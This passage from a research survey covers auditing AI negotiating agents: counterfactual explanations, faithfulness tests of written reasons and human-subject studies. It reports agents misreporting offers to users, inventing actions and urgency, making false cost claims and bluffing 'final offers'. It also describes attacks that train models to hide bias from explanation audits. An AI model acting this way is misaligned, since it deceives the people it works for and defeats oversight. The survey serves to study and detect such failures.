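In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate such ranges for whole sequences of decisions. They allow for the uncertainty in probabilities estimated from limited data and for the different causal mechanisms that could produce those probabilities. They rule out some counterintuitive mechanisms, because otherwise the range for a single step is often 0 to 1.

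In one grid-world test, the policy under study had a true value of 333. With estimates from 10,000 recorded runs, the calculated range for that value averaged 183 to 398. A million runs narrowed it to 241 to 389. Even with the exact probabilities, it was 249 to 387, so beyond a certain point more data hardly narrows the range.

The method can also find the fewest past moves that someone would have had to change to reach a given result even in the worst case. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, plans based on the ranges had an average worst-case value of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for plans based on one popular assumption about the mechanism. This comparison favours the method, which was designed for the worst case, but the worst case is the right standard for a firm that wants to tell a supplier that another offer would definitely have led to a deal. The tests used small simulated worlds,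 and none involved bargaining.

### Policies built to mislead

So far, this section has assumed that no one trained the policy to produce misleading explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a developer can train a model so that its counterfactuals hide unequal treatment. Their models were classifiers that predicted credit risk or violent crime.

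Many counterfactual algorithms search by hill-climbing. They start from a person's data and keep making small improvements until no small step helps, so where they stop depends on where they start. Slack and colleagues trained each model together with a small secret change to the inputs. For ordinary inputs, the search found counterfactuals equally far from the applicants' data in two groups, so the model looked fair. Adding the secret change to the favoured group's inputs led the search to much closer counterfactuals, which let that group obtain a better decision with much less effort.

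The most extreme case was a model that predicted crime in American communities. The average distances for the two groups were 35.7 and 35.3, and the secret change cut the second to 1.8. The model was still almost as accurate as an unmanipulated one (80.9% against 81.2%), so its accuracy did not reveal the manipulation. Across four algorithms and two data sets, the change reduced the distance by factors of 1.8 to 20.1.

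A dishonest vendor of negotiating agents might try something similar. Suppose its agent offers $42 to any seller whose asking price ends in one cent, and the vendor tells its favourite suppliers about this rule. An auditor who starts from ordinary prices and takes small steps towards a better offer could miss the exception. The scheme would then be missing from the auditor's report, even though every counterfactual in it was true.

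Slack and colleagues found that starting the search from a randomly shifted point reduced the twentyfold advantage to 1.2 times, although the manipulated model was also less accurate in that test, at 75.3%. Searching over fewer features and using smaller models also helped. Their attack assumes that the developer knows which algorithm the auditor will use, which is a reason to keep that choice secret even though the rest of the procedure should be fixed in advance. An exhaustive search has no starting point to exploit, but its steps must be fine enough to include the odd cent.

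Developers can also tailor a tree to hide what an agent does. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers fitted surrogates that scored well on fidelity but looked fairer than the original model. A vendor could use the one-question tree to hide how its agent treats generous sellers, because the tree reaches 96% fidelity without including concessions. Comparing fidelity between groups can expose such a tree, though any imperfect copy will show some differences.

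Nobody seems to have published a version of Slack and colleagues' attack for policies trained by reinforcement learning. That is weak reassurance, because the basic idea of rewarding a model for looking fair to a known test could also be applied to a negotiating agent. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that exploit explanations instead of manipulating them. The attacker uses an explanation to find out which inputs matter most to an agent, then disturbs those inputs to make it perform badly. A seller who obtained the buyer's explanations could do much the same.

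### A test with a planted rule

All these disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows the true rule inside a trained network. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing a rule in advance, designing practice sellers against whom that rule earns the most, and training a negotiating agent on them by reinforcement learning. They would then check that the agent learned the rule. The example agent has 10 × 11 × 21, or 2,310, states in the ranges used above, so they could check its offer in every state and list any exceptions.

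They would also plant a decoy by setting large budgets mainly in negotiations with plenty of time, to catch methods that rely on correlations. Each method would then get the same number of queries to the policy, and the researchers would count how many real conditions it named and how many false ones. For the example agent, the scores would be:

| Explanation | Real conditions named (of 2) | False conditions named |
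|---|---|---|
| One-question tree about time | 1 | 0 |
| One-question tree about the budget | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual, in $1 steps | 1 | 0 |
| Full edge of the region | 2 | 0 |
| Two-question tree | 2 | 0 |

One rule would prove little, so the researchers might plant a hundred, including some with more conditions, some that depend on earlier offers and some that randomise. If one method fully recovered 80 of them and another 60, the gap would be too large to be due to chance. In a harder version, a separate team would train the agents to conceal their rules. Action counterfactuals describe the seller's likely reaction, so to test them the researchers would instead use a seller with known behaviour and compare the predicted gains with the real ones.

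Slack and colleagues came closest to such an experiment when they planted a known disparity and showed that four algorithms failed to reveal it. Nobody appears to have done the same with a negotiating policy. Planted rules would probably be tidier than those produced by training, so a method that scored well might still fail on a real agent. A low score would still count against the method, because one that misses a two-condition rule in an agent with three inputs is unlikely to do better on a larger agent.

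## Do written reasons match what the agent did?

An auditor can check a counterfactual statement or a decision tree by running the policy. A stated reason is harder to check, though it is easier to get. If a language-model agent writes "I bid $38 because your budget is tight", the auditor has to change the budget and see whether the bid changes as the stated reason implies.

### The change-and-mention test

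Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a test of this kind for ordinary questions. They ask a language model a question, insert one word or phrase into it, and ask again. In their example, the model has to say why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. With the word "secretly" inserted, it answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Because the questions differ only in that word, the word must have changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

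The same test works for an offer. Suppose a language-model agent follows the hidden rule from the $38 example and writes a reason for each bid. The auditor changes one fact, records whether the bid changes, and checks whether the reason for the original bid mentions that fact. There are four possible outcomes:

| Fact changed | New bid | Mentioned in the reason for $38? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
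| Seller's concession, $3 to $1 | $42 | Yes | Faithful: a real influence, disclosed |
| Seller's concession, $3 to $1 | $42 | No | Unfaithful: a real influence, hidden |
| Budget, $50 to $45 | $38 | Yes | Unfaithful: an influence that did not exist |
| Budget, $50 to $45 | $38 | No | Faithful: an irrelevant fact, left out |

"I bid $38 because your budget is tight" fails on both facts, since it mentions the budget and omits the concession.

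Some earlier tests counted only the cases in which the changed fact had an influence. An agent could get a perfect score on such a test by listing every fact it knew. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a measure that covers all four outcomes, the correlation between influence and mention. Let *a* to *d* be the number of tests with each outcome, in the order of the table. The correlation is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

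Suppose the changed fact alters the bid in 100 of 200 tests. If the agent mentions the fact in 80 of those 100 tests and in 20 of the others, φ is 0.6. A perfectly faithful agent scores 1, and one that always or never mentions the fact scores 0.

As in any paired test of a language model, the auditor has to repeat each version and compare the averages. The test can also count a misleading reason as faithful. "The seller conceded $3, so I rewarded them with a better offer" would pass because it mentions the concession, even when the concession actually led the agent to offer less.

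The test can also reject a true reason. Suppose three rounds are left and the seller has conceded only $1. Either fact alone is enough for the hidden rule to produce a bid of $42, so changing only one of them doesn't change the bid. An agent that correctly named both facts as reasons would therefore fail the test for each. Changing both facts together would show that they affect the bid.

### Reasoning models, and what training does to them

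*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues nudged language models towards particular answers. The models' step-by-step reasoning shifted with the nudge but never mentioned it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues deleted parts of a model's reasoning or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer depended on the text. Cheah and colleagues sum up the result as showing that models do not reliably use the reasoning they write.

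Since then, developers have released reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, but this has not solved the problem. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied a mention test to such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues were still looking for biases that models fail to mention. Cheah and colleagues take the general view that explanations may become more plausible, but not more faithful, as models become more capable.

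It is unclear whether reinforcement learning makes written reasons more faithful. Cheah and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which training on human preferences improved faithfulness in some settings. Huynh and colleagues cite RFEval, which reports that training of this general kind can make reasoning less faithful while accuracy stays the same. The two findings are compatible, because the effect presumably depends on what the reward measures. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly encourage a model to describe its own decision accurately, and neither did the price-based reward for Liu and colleagues' buyer.

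The second finding matters more to a firm that buys a negotiating agent. If accuracy can hold steady while faithfulness falls, good prices after training are no evidence that the agent's written reasons are still faithful.

### What agents told their own users

An agent's statements about what has happened in a negotiation are easier to check than its reasons, because an auditor can compare them with the record. Pan and colleagues made this comparison in the experiment described earlier, in which some agents could consult a simulated user. The agents were general-purpose models working from instructions, with no special training in negotiation. The user could not see the messages between the two agents and had to rely on its own agent's reports.

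In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled that user at least once. There were 5,600 such games (seven games, eight models and 100 runs of each), so this happened in about 800 of them. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and looked for three kinds of misconduct:

| Conduct towards the user | Example | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting the negotiation | Reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48 | 13.0% |
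| Inventing an action | Claiming to have sent a counteroffer that was never sent | 3.3% |
| Inventing urgency | Giving the user two minutes to object, in a game with no time limit | 2.5% |

Some games contained more than one kind. In one game, an agent urged its user to take a deal, saying the seller refused to go lower, though the seller had never said so.

Models differed greatly in how often they misled their users. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 50.0% of games and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol may have judged models from its own family leniently, but DeepSeek V4 Flash also had a low rate, at 5.1%. A firm could therefore avoid much of this problem by choosing a model with a low rate.

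Agents behaved this way even without a demanding user. When the user answered every question with a stock phrase, the rate was still 8.6%. In one of these games, the agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

The misconduct didn't help the agent, either. The correlation between misreporting and the agent's payoff was 0.03, and the other kinds of misconduct were no more beneficial. Pan and colleagues conclude that the misconduct is a failure rather than a tactic, which seems right.

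Agents acting for a user also misrepresented that user's wishes to the other side. One user described a figure as a strong target and not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of games with a user, compared with 2.92% of games without one. Doing so had almost no relationship with the payoff, so there is little evidence that it worked as a bluff.

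### Accurate beliefs and poor bargaining

An agent's reasoning can also be accurate and still give its principal the wrong impression. Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of a language model, Qwen3-235B, negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty, and each side had private weights for them. In some trials, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. The researchers ran 100 trials for each arrangement and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Neither model had extra training in negotiation.

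The models described these priorities accurately but did not reliably get better deals. When only the seller received a summary, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. The seller apparently used its information about the buyer to please the buyer.

To see how this happened, Cosentino and colleagues computed two numbers for each new offer. One adds up the agent's moves towards what it believes the other side wants:

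*c* = Σ max(0, *d*·Δ),

where Δ is the change in a term and *d* is 1 or −1, depending on whether the agent believes the other side wants more or less of it. The other averages the changes in the *K* terms that matter most to the agent itself, counting a change as positive if it helps the agent:

*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(*θ*)·Δ,

where *θ* is the agent's own weight for the term.

Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1. A seller believes that the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery, so it cuts the price by 0.2 and the delivery time by 0.1. Then *c* is 0.3. If the seller cares most about the price and the down payment, and the down payment does not change, *g* is −0.1. A skilled seller would have asked for a larger down payment in return, which could have made both numbers positive. The models often conceded without getting enough back.

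This failure differs from the invented budget in the $38 example. The seller's belief about the buyer probably did affect its offer, so a reason mentioning that belief could pass the change-and-mention test. But a manager who read "The buyer's top priority is fast delivery" would probably assume the agent was using this to get a better price, when it was conceding the delivery date without getting a better price in return.

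Cosentino and colleagues also tried to make the models trade properly by requiring them to state, before each offer, which term they would give up and what they would ask for in return. The individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. A principal who saw a neat plan before every offer would have been understandably but wrongly impressed.

### Private reasons and public claims

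In some experiments, an agent's private reasoning contradicts its own next move. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) varied how much ten language models knew about each other's values in several kinds of market. These, too, were general-purpose models working from instructions. In one market, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item, and each wrote private reasoning that the other could not see.

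In 13 of 270 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal that would lose it money. In 11 of those 13, it had concluded in its written reasoning that it should reject the deal. For example, as a buyer that valued the item at $41.40, it tried to accept a price of $55 after calculating the loss and ending its reasoning with "negative, reject instead". In the other two, it wrongly described the deal as profitable in its reasoning. A safeguard in the software blocked all 13 deals.

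An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the agent turned down those 11 offers. One possible cause of the mismatch is that the model wrote its acceptance before its reasoning, which would then have come too late to correct the mistake. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring the agent to write its reasoning before it acts.

Private reasoning was more useful in another negotiation. Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that had cost it $22.40, and GPT-5.1 offered $25. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that this would give it a profit of $2.60 but that it should push for more. It then told the buyer that $25 was below its cost and asked for $34. In its own reasoning, the buyer took this false claim as evidence that the true cost was above $25. It raised its offer to $26, but the seller rejected that too, and they missed a deal that would have benefited both.

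An auditor could catch the false claim here by comparing the public message with the private reasoning, or with the cost figure alone. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not prove that the agent intended to deceive or that the claim caused the buyer to raise its offer. The false statement may still be a problem for a principal, whatever produced it, because the agent made it on the principal's behalf.

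Public descriptions of an offer can be just as unreliable. In a market where agents exchanged several goods, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the counteroffer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and they eventually reached a fairer deal. An auditor who knows both sides' values can check such a claim with simple arithmetic.

### When an agent learns to say "final offer"

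All the agents in the last three studies negotiated from instructions alone. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained one. Their method, SocialRL, starts with a small version of Qwen3 that has 4 billion weights. For bargaining over goods advertised on Craigslist, the model first learned by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The buyer's reward was

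*r* = (listing price − agreed price) / (listing price − target price),

cut off at 0 and 1. With a listing price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and ended up paying $275, which earned 0. The trained buyer opened at $150 and settled at $190, which earned the maximum of 1.

Training also changed what the buyer wrote. The untrained model gave away its private target in 52.7% of its messages. After imitation, it did so in 1.0%, and the share of messages that cited market prices or similar items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. Reinforcement learning then added firmness. Expressions such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3% of messages. (Another count in the same paper, which presumably covers more expressions, puts firm language at 23%, up from 3% both before training and after imitation.)

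Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some of the market references were fabricated, since the buyer had no information about comparable prices. They did not test whether the "final offers" were final. There is some reason to doubt that they were, because the reward depends only on the price, so the buyer earns as much if the seller gives in to a false "final offer" as to a true one. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained bluffed this way over the bottle of cologne.

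An agent's claim that an offer is final would be easy to test. Suppose the agent writes "$165 is my final offer". If it later bids $170 or accepts $190, the statement was false. If the seller accepts $165 at once, a researcher can't tell from the record whether the agent would have gone higher, but could restart the negotiation from that message with a seller who refuses. If the agent raised its bid in 60 of 100 such runs, sellers would have little reason to believe its "final offer". A principal may not object to bluffing, but firms that promise their suppliers honest dealing would need this figure before using the agent.

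In the four games Hua and colleagues analysed in this way, training also left less private reasoning for an auditor to read. The trained agents wrote less in total per turn, although their messages to the other side became longer. The remaining reasoning could be better or worse as evidence, and nobody can tell which from its length.

Hua and colleagues also studied written reasoning directly, with a version of the model trained only by imitation. Before and after choosing each move, it wrote down what the other side wanted and how the other side would respond. Models trained on these full examples earned an average of 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.500 for models trained on the moves alone. Accurate predictions of the other side's response were associated with better results, but accurate statements of its preferences hardly were. That fits the car negotiations, in which the models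 identified what the other side wanted but gained little from it. An auditor can also check a prediction such as "the seller will reject this" against what happens on the next turn.

### Paying a model to mention the right things

Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for getting their written reasons right, which answers a possible objection from those who trust such reasons, that developers have never done this. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions a fact that changed the answer or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. It scores the explanation of a single answer, whereas Pres and colleagues' reward scores a model's description of its general behaviour.

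The researchers worked with two language models of about 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on questions about everyday reasoning. In one version they inserted a single word, as in the "secretly" example, and in the other an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They chose the examples so that the insertion had changed the answer in exactly half of them, so a model could not earn a high reward by never mentioning the insertion. The model wrote 16 explanations for each question, and the training made the better ones more probable.

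Before training, mention and influence were almost unrelated. Afterwards, on new questions of the same type, the correlations were:

| Kind of insertion | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| A single word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Someone's opinion | 0.664 | 0.607 |

If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a correlation of 0.664 means that about 83% of its explanations are right about the inserted fact, and a correlation of 0.404 means that about 70% are. Both rates are much better than chance, but an auditor would still read many false explanations.

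The skill carried over to other sets of questions, where the highest correlation was 0.691, but mostly not to another kind of insertion. When Llama had learned only from single words, it scored 0.178 on opinions, which corresponds to about 59% of explanations. It did not show a similar gain from opinions to single words, and Qwen3 showed no such gain in either direction. This is a serious limit for bargaining, because a developer who trained an agent to admit the influence of the seller's concessions could not assume that it would also admit the influence of the seller's name.

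In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552, but they still left the word out of their explanations. A manager who gets a vague reason from a negotiating agent might therefore do better to ask a direct question, such as "Would you have offered more if the seller had conceded less?"

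These results call for caution, partly because the paper's text gives the same scores on opinions for the explanation training and the yes-or-no training, so one set may be a mistake. Before training, the researchers determined which insertions mattered, and they did not repeat this during training, although a model's answers can change as it learns. They write in one place that the final test used the trained model's answers and in another that it used the original model's. If it used the original model's answers, the scores partly measure how well the trained model explains decisions it might no longer make.

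The models also wrote each explanation in a separate step, after giving the answer. The method therefore improves the kind of explanation a manager would get by asking an agent about its offers afterwards. It has not been tried on the reasoning an agent writes before it bids, and neither model was negotiating.

Developers could instead make the written reasons depend on the agent's calculation. Huynh and colleagues built a system that recognises emotions from facial movements and then describes those movements in words. The system makes it hard for the language model to name a movement unless an internal value indicates that it is present, so setting that value to zero also removes the movement from the text. Without this constraint, the language model's explanations were unfaithful. Developers could build a similar link for a numerical bidder with three inputs, but it is hard to see how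 they would build one for an agent that reads a whole conversation.

### The same negotiator, before and after training

A firm buying a negotiator trained by reinforcement learning would want to know whether the training made its written reasons less faithful to what it did. No published study seems to have run the change-and-mention test on the same negotiator before and after that training. Pan, Cosentino, Erdogan and their colleagues studied agents without it. Hua and colleagues trained a negotiator but did not test whether its reasons were faithful, and Cheah and colleagues tested the reasons of agents that did not negotiate.

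The experiment would not be difficult, because a developer using SocialRL can already save the Craigslist buyer before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. Researchers would put each version into the same 1,000 situations and change one fact at a time, such as the seller's last concession, the time left or the buyer's target. They would repeat each run to average out chance, and work out separately for each version which facts affect its bids.

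That last step matters because training can make reasons less faithful without changing a word of them. Suppose the results for the seller's concession were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the concession changed the bid | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, reason mentioned the concession | 120 (60%) | 120 (30%) |
| Other situations in which the reason mentioned it | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 600 (13%) |
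| φ | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The agent mentions the concession 200 times in both columns, so a manager who read its reasons would notice no difference. But training has made it respond to concessions twice as often, and it now omits that influence from its reasons in 280 situations instead of 80. Training could also have the opposite effect, since an agent that plans its bids in writing might learn to follow its plans more closely. A fourth version, trained with an additional reward for accurate mentions, would show whether a firm can have truthful reasons without paying higher prices.

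## Do explanations help the people who read them?

A faithful explanation is useful to an auditor only if the auditor draws the right conclusions from it. Researchers who test explanations on people measure four outcomes, and it is easy to mistake success on one for success on another. For the $38 offer, they would be:

| Outcome | What a researcher might ask the manager |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Was this explanation clear and convincing? |
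| Trusting the agent | Would you let this agent negotiate for you? |
| Predicting its moves | What will it offer if the seller concedes $1 with six rounds left? |
| Catching its faults | Is anything wrong with how this agent bargains, and if so, what? |

An auditor needs to predict the agent's moves and catch its faults. Readers would probably say they liked and trusted the false account about leaving room in the budget, but a manager who believed it would predict the wrong bids and never notice how the agent treats generous sellers.

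### Liking an explanation

In one study, Zahedi and colleagues tested AITA's answers on 38 computer science and engineering students, who judged how AITA had divided the work in a restaurant kitchen and in a class project. Those who objected read three replies and rated each from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how understandable it was. One reply described the negotiation that would follow from the student's alternative. Another listed everyone's costs for every division. The third was deliberately uninformative, stating only that the others would refuse the alternative and that the team would perform worse.

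The students found the negotiation the most convincing and the empty reply the least. This result seems to rest on only 27 ratings, nine for each reply, because most students had already accepted AITA's division (84% in the kitchen and 86% in the class project). When the ratings are ranked from lowest to highest, the average rank is about 19 for the negotiation, 16 for the list of costs and 7 for the empty reply, so the empty reply is well below the other two, which are close together. The ratings for understandability hardly differed. That makes sense, since a sentence with almost no content is easy to understand, but it also makes a high rating for clarity weak evidence of an explanation's value.

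In the other study, 40 graduate students considered how to divide the work on a research paper. Only 55% thought AITA's division was fair. The rest read only the negotiation, and on average they found it understandable and moderately convincing. No participant in either study was asked to predict what AITA would do or to find a mistake in its reasoning.

People also prefer some true counterfactuals to others. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 crowd workers refused loan applications, each with two possible changes that would have got the loan approved. One change was closer to the original application by the usual measure of distance, and the other was closer once the researchers had weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. The usual measure predicted the workers' preference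 in only 63.81% of cases, where guessing would have given 50%, and the researchers' weighted measure predicted about 36%.

A larger study, with 41 people, used each person's choices in a first session to estimate how hard they found each change. Each person made 25 choices, and the estimates became their personal weights. In a second session, 80.2% of participants' choices matched the option their own weights favoured. Many participants also had firm limits. One would not consider any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years.

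Selecting explanations to suit their readers is useful for giving advice, but an auditor should be wary of it. The manager in the example can start a negotiation later but cannot make a seller concede less, so the manager would probably prefer to hear that the agent offers $42 when three rounds are left. A system that learned this preference would stop mentioning the seller's concession, which is the condition an auditor most needs to know about.

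### Trusting the agent

Three bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology tested whether a description of a negotiating assistant affects people's trust in it. For *Negotiating task allocation in a team*, Luu (2023) recruited 30 people with a technical background. They bargained with a computer opponent over how to divide the work of making a pizza and the pizza itself. An assistant suggested bids to them, using a fixed, hand-written strategy that never conceded anything. Half of the participants read a true description of this strategy, while the other half read, falsely, that the assistant's bids would become steadily more favourable to the opponent. All participants then answered eight questions about trust, for a total score between 8 and 40.

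The average trust score was 26.20 with the true description and 23.73 with the false one (p = 0.129). If the descriptions made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 13% of such experiments, so Luu rightly draws no conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 5.7 points, so the true description may have had no effect or may have raised trust by more than a standard deviation. The result therefore isn't evidence that people trust a misdescribed agent just as much. An experiment with 15 people in each group would detect a real difference of 2.5 points only about a third of the time. Luu would have needed about 50 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

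The false description also made the assistant sound accommodating, and people who dislike hard bargaining may have trusted it more for that reason, which would hide some of the trust lost through the mismatch. Hasdemir (2023), in *The Effect of Different Explanations of Conceder Negotiation Style on the Trust*, swapped the strategies, so that the assistant conceded and the false description made it sound tough. Hasdemir concluded that people tend to trust an agent less when it does not behave as described. Germanov (2023), in *How truthful explanation of a conceder negotiation agent affects human trust*, compared a true description of a conceding assistant with a neutral one. Average trust was 24.86 with the true description and 22.53 with the neutral one, again with 15 technical students in each group, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). True descriptions may well increase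 trust a little, but the sample is too small to establish this.

Even a clear increase in trust would not always be good. In a study by Singh and colleagues, robot users who had seen explanations reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034), although they had just watched the robot go wrong in all four of its tasks. At least one question asked about "the tool", so some people may have been rating the error report instead of the robot. An auditor wants readers to trust good agents more and bad ones less, so an explanation that raises trust in every agent makes the auditor's job harder.

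### Acting on advice

An experiment with money can measure whether people act on the trust they report in questionnaires. Erlei, Awounang Nekdem and colleagues (2020) ran ultimatum games with 1,178 crowd workers for *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior*. In this game, a proposer offers part of a dollar to a responder, who has separately named the smallest share they would accept. If the offer is lower, both get nothing.

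In several versions of the game, proposers made an offer and could then consult a computer program before revising it. The program was a simple statistical model that did not use reinforcement learning. It calculated from earlier games that an even split earned proposers the most, and it showed how likely a responder was to accept any offer the proposer typed in. With this advice and no explanation, the share of offers too low for the responder to accept dropped from 31% to 23%. If every proposer had followed the program's recommendation, it would have dropped to 6%.

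Another group also read an explanation of how the program had learned its recommendation. This group queried the program more often than the group without the explanation (2.6 times on average, compared with 2.0) but changed its offers less (by 2.5 cents, compared with 5.6). Erlei and colleagues conclude that the explanation increased use of the program but reduced trust in it.

The evidence for reduced trust is weak. Before seeing the program or any explanation, proposers in the explanation group offered 47.0 cents on average, against 41.5 in the group with no explanation, so they had less room to move toward the recommended 50 cents. A measure meant to capture how much of the gap people closed was slightly higher with the explanation, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.65). A third group, which read the same explanation along with figures for the program's accuracy, changed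 its offers by 5.6 cents, the same as the group with no explanation. It is safer to conclude that explanations made people more curious about the program but did not make them follow it more.

### Predicting moves

*Recognising and Explaining Bidding Strategies in Negotiation Support Systems* (Koeman, Hindriks and colleagues, 2019) is the negotiation study closest to what an auditor needs, because its participants had to recognise an opponent's strategy. In the study, 84 crowd workers each bargained over a job contract with four automated opponents. Every opponent followed one of four well-known hand-written strategies, which the workers had studied beforehand. After each of the opponent's moves, the workers guessed its strategy, and some of them received an explanation whenever a move did not fit their guess.

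Overall, the workers identified 44% of their opponents, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing. Those who received explanations identified 15.3% more than those who did not (p = 0.009). The 15.3% seems to be in percentage points, which would mean about 0.6 more of the four opponents.

The wording of the explanations seems to matter. Koeman and colleagues began with messages that only pointed out the inconsistency. Applied to a buyer's agent, such a message might read:

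> An agent that matches concessions would not normally hold its bid after a $3 concession.

After two pilot studies, they switched to messages that named the strategies the move did fit:

> Holding a bid after a $3 concession is more consistent with a hardliner.

They report that the second kind worked better, but give no figures for the comparison. This is easy to believe because the second message also contains part of the answer, so the experiment mostly shows that people can use a good hint. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not follow a strategy that has a name, in which case nobody could write such a hint. Another reason for caution is that 114 of the 198 people who started the task did not finish it.

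Gajcin and Dusparic tested prediction more directly, with two agents trained by reinforcement learning to shoot the dragon in RACCER's grid world. Participants saw each agent's move in ten states, along with counterfactual states in which it would have moved differently. They then predicted its move in ten new states without help. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals got 76.19% right, and the 58 who had seen those of the rival method, GANterfactual-RL, got 70.94%, a difference of about one answer in 20. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so we can't tell how much of the 76% came from simply seeing the agents' moves.

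The same people did badly when asked to choose the right agent for a given purpose, a task that an auditor might care about more. One agent avoided costly moves and the other tried to finish quickly. Participants chose correctly in 53% of cases with RACCER and 59% with the rival method, when guessing would give 50%. They could predict many single moves without having understood what the agents were trying to achieve. A manager could likewise learn to predict a purchasing agent's next bid without knowing whether it puts a low price ahead of a quick deal.

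Amitai and colleagues asked only about such priorities. Their participants, also crowd workers, watched simulated cars that had learned different driving styles by reinforcement learning. They judged which of two rewards, such as those for speed and changing lanes, had more influence on each car's driving. The first study had 115 participants, who each saw one kind of explanation, and the second had 49, who saw all three.

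| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction, first study (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes, no explanation | 31% | not tested | 5.4 |
| COViz, the two futures side by side | 42% | 40% | 4.9 |
| Reward decomposition, as a bar chart | 45% | 48% | 5.1 |
| Both together | 64% | 63% | 5.3 |

Combining the two explanations raised accuracy by 15 to 23 percentage points over either one alone, a large gain. The absolute accuracy is harder to judge, because guessing between two rewards would presumably score 50%, yet Amitai and colleagues describe even the scores in the forties as better than random.

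The group with the lowest accuracy gave the highest average satisfaction rating, though the differences in satisfaction could be due to chance. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combined explanation last. Amitai and colleagues would have recommended the explanation that led to the most wrong answers if they had only asked people which one they liked.

### Catching faults

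The reverse world model of Singh and colleagues has the best result for helping people find out what went wrong. They showed 70 people recruited online a video of a simulated robot, trained by reinforcement learning, that failed to make coffee properly because someone had changed its surroundings. All participants also saw four snapshots from the video. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the scene would have had to look for the robot to act correctly. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

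| What had changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| An essential object was blocked | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The people with explanations also reported less mental effort and took no longer than those without. This is a much bigger effect than in any of the prediction studies.

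However, the participants knew from the start that the robot had failed. An auditor with ten thousand negotiations first has to notice that something is wrong, and then find the important moment, which Singh and colleagues had picked out for their participants in one of the snapshots. The study also could not measure false alarms, because all the robots failed. The cause of each failure lay in the robot's surroundings, whereas in the $38 example the fault is in the policy and the negotiation looks normal.

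### When the counterparty reads the explanation

So far, the readers have been on the agent's side or have had no stake in what it does. A supplier who reads an explanation of the buyer's agent may use it to get a higher price.

Erlei and colleagues also studied responders. In two groups, responders named the smallest share they would accept, then learned that the proposer could consult a program. They could change their minimum before the game was settled. One group learned only that the program existed, and the other also read how it worked.

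| | Program mentioned | Program explained |
|---|---|---|
| Responders who judged it unfair | 34% | 25% |
| Average change in the minimum, up or down | 10.2 cents | 4.2 cents |
| Average minimum, before and after | 41.4 → 43.8 cents | 38.9 → 41.1 cents |
| Offers rejected, before and after | 22.9% → 27.6% | 20.0% → 24.7% |

Of the responders given no explanation, 34% thought the program unfair, and these people raised their minimum by about 7.8 cents on average, a rise that is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The explanation seems to have calmed some responders, since fewer called the program unfair and they changed their minimums less, though the fall from 34% to 25% could be chance. The explanation did not protect the proposers' deals. In both groups, the average minimum rose by a little over 2 cents and the share of rejected offers rose by about 5 percentage points.

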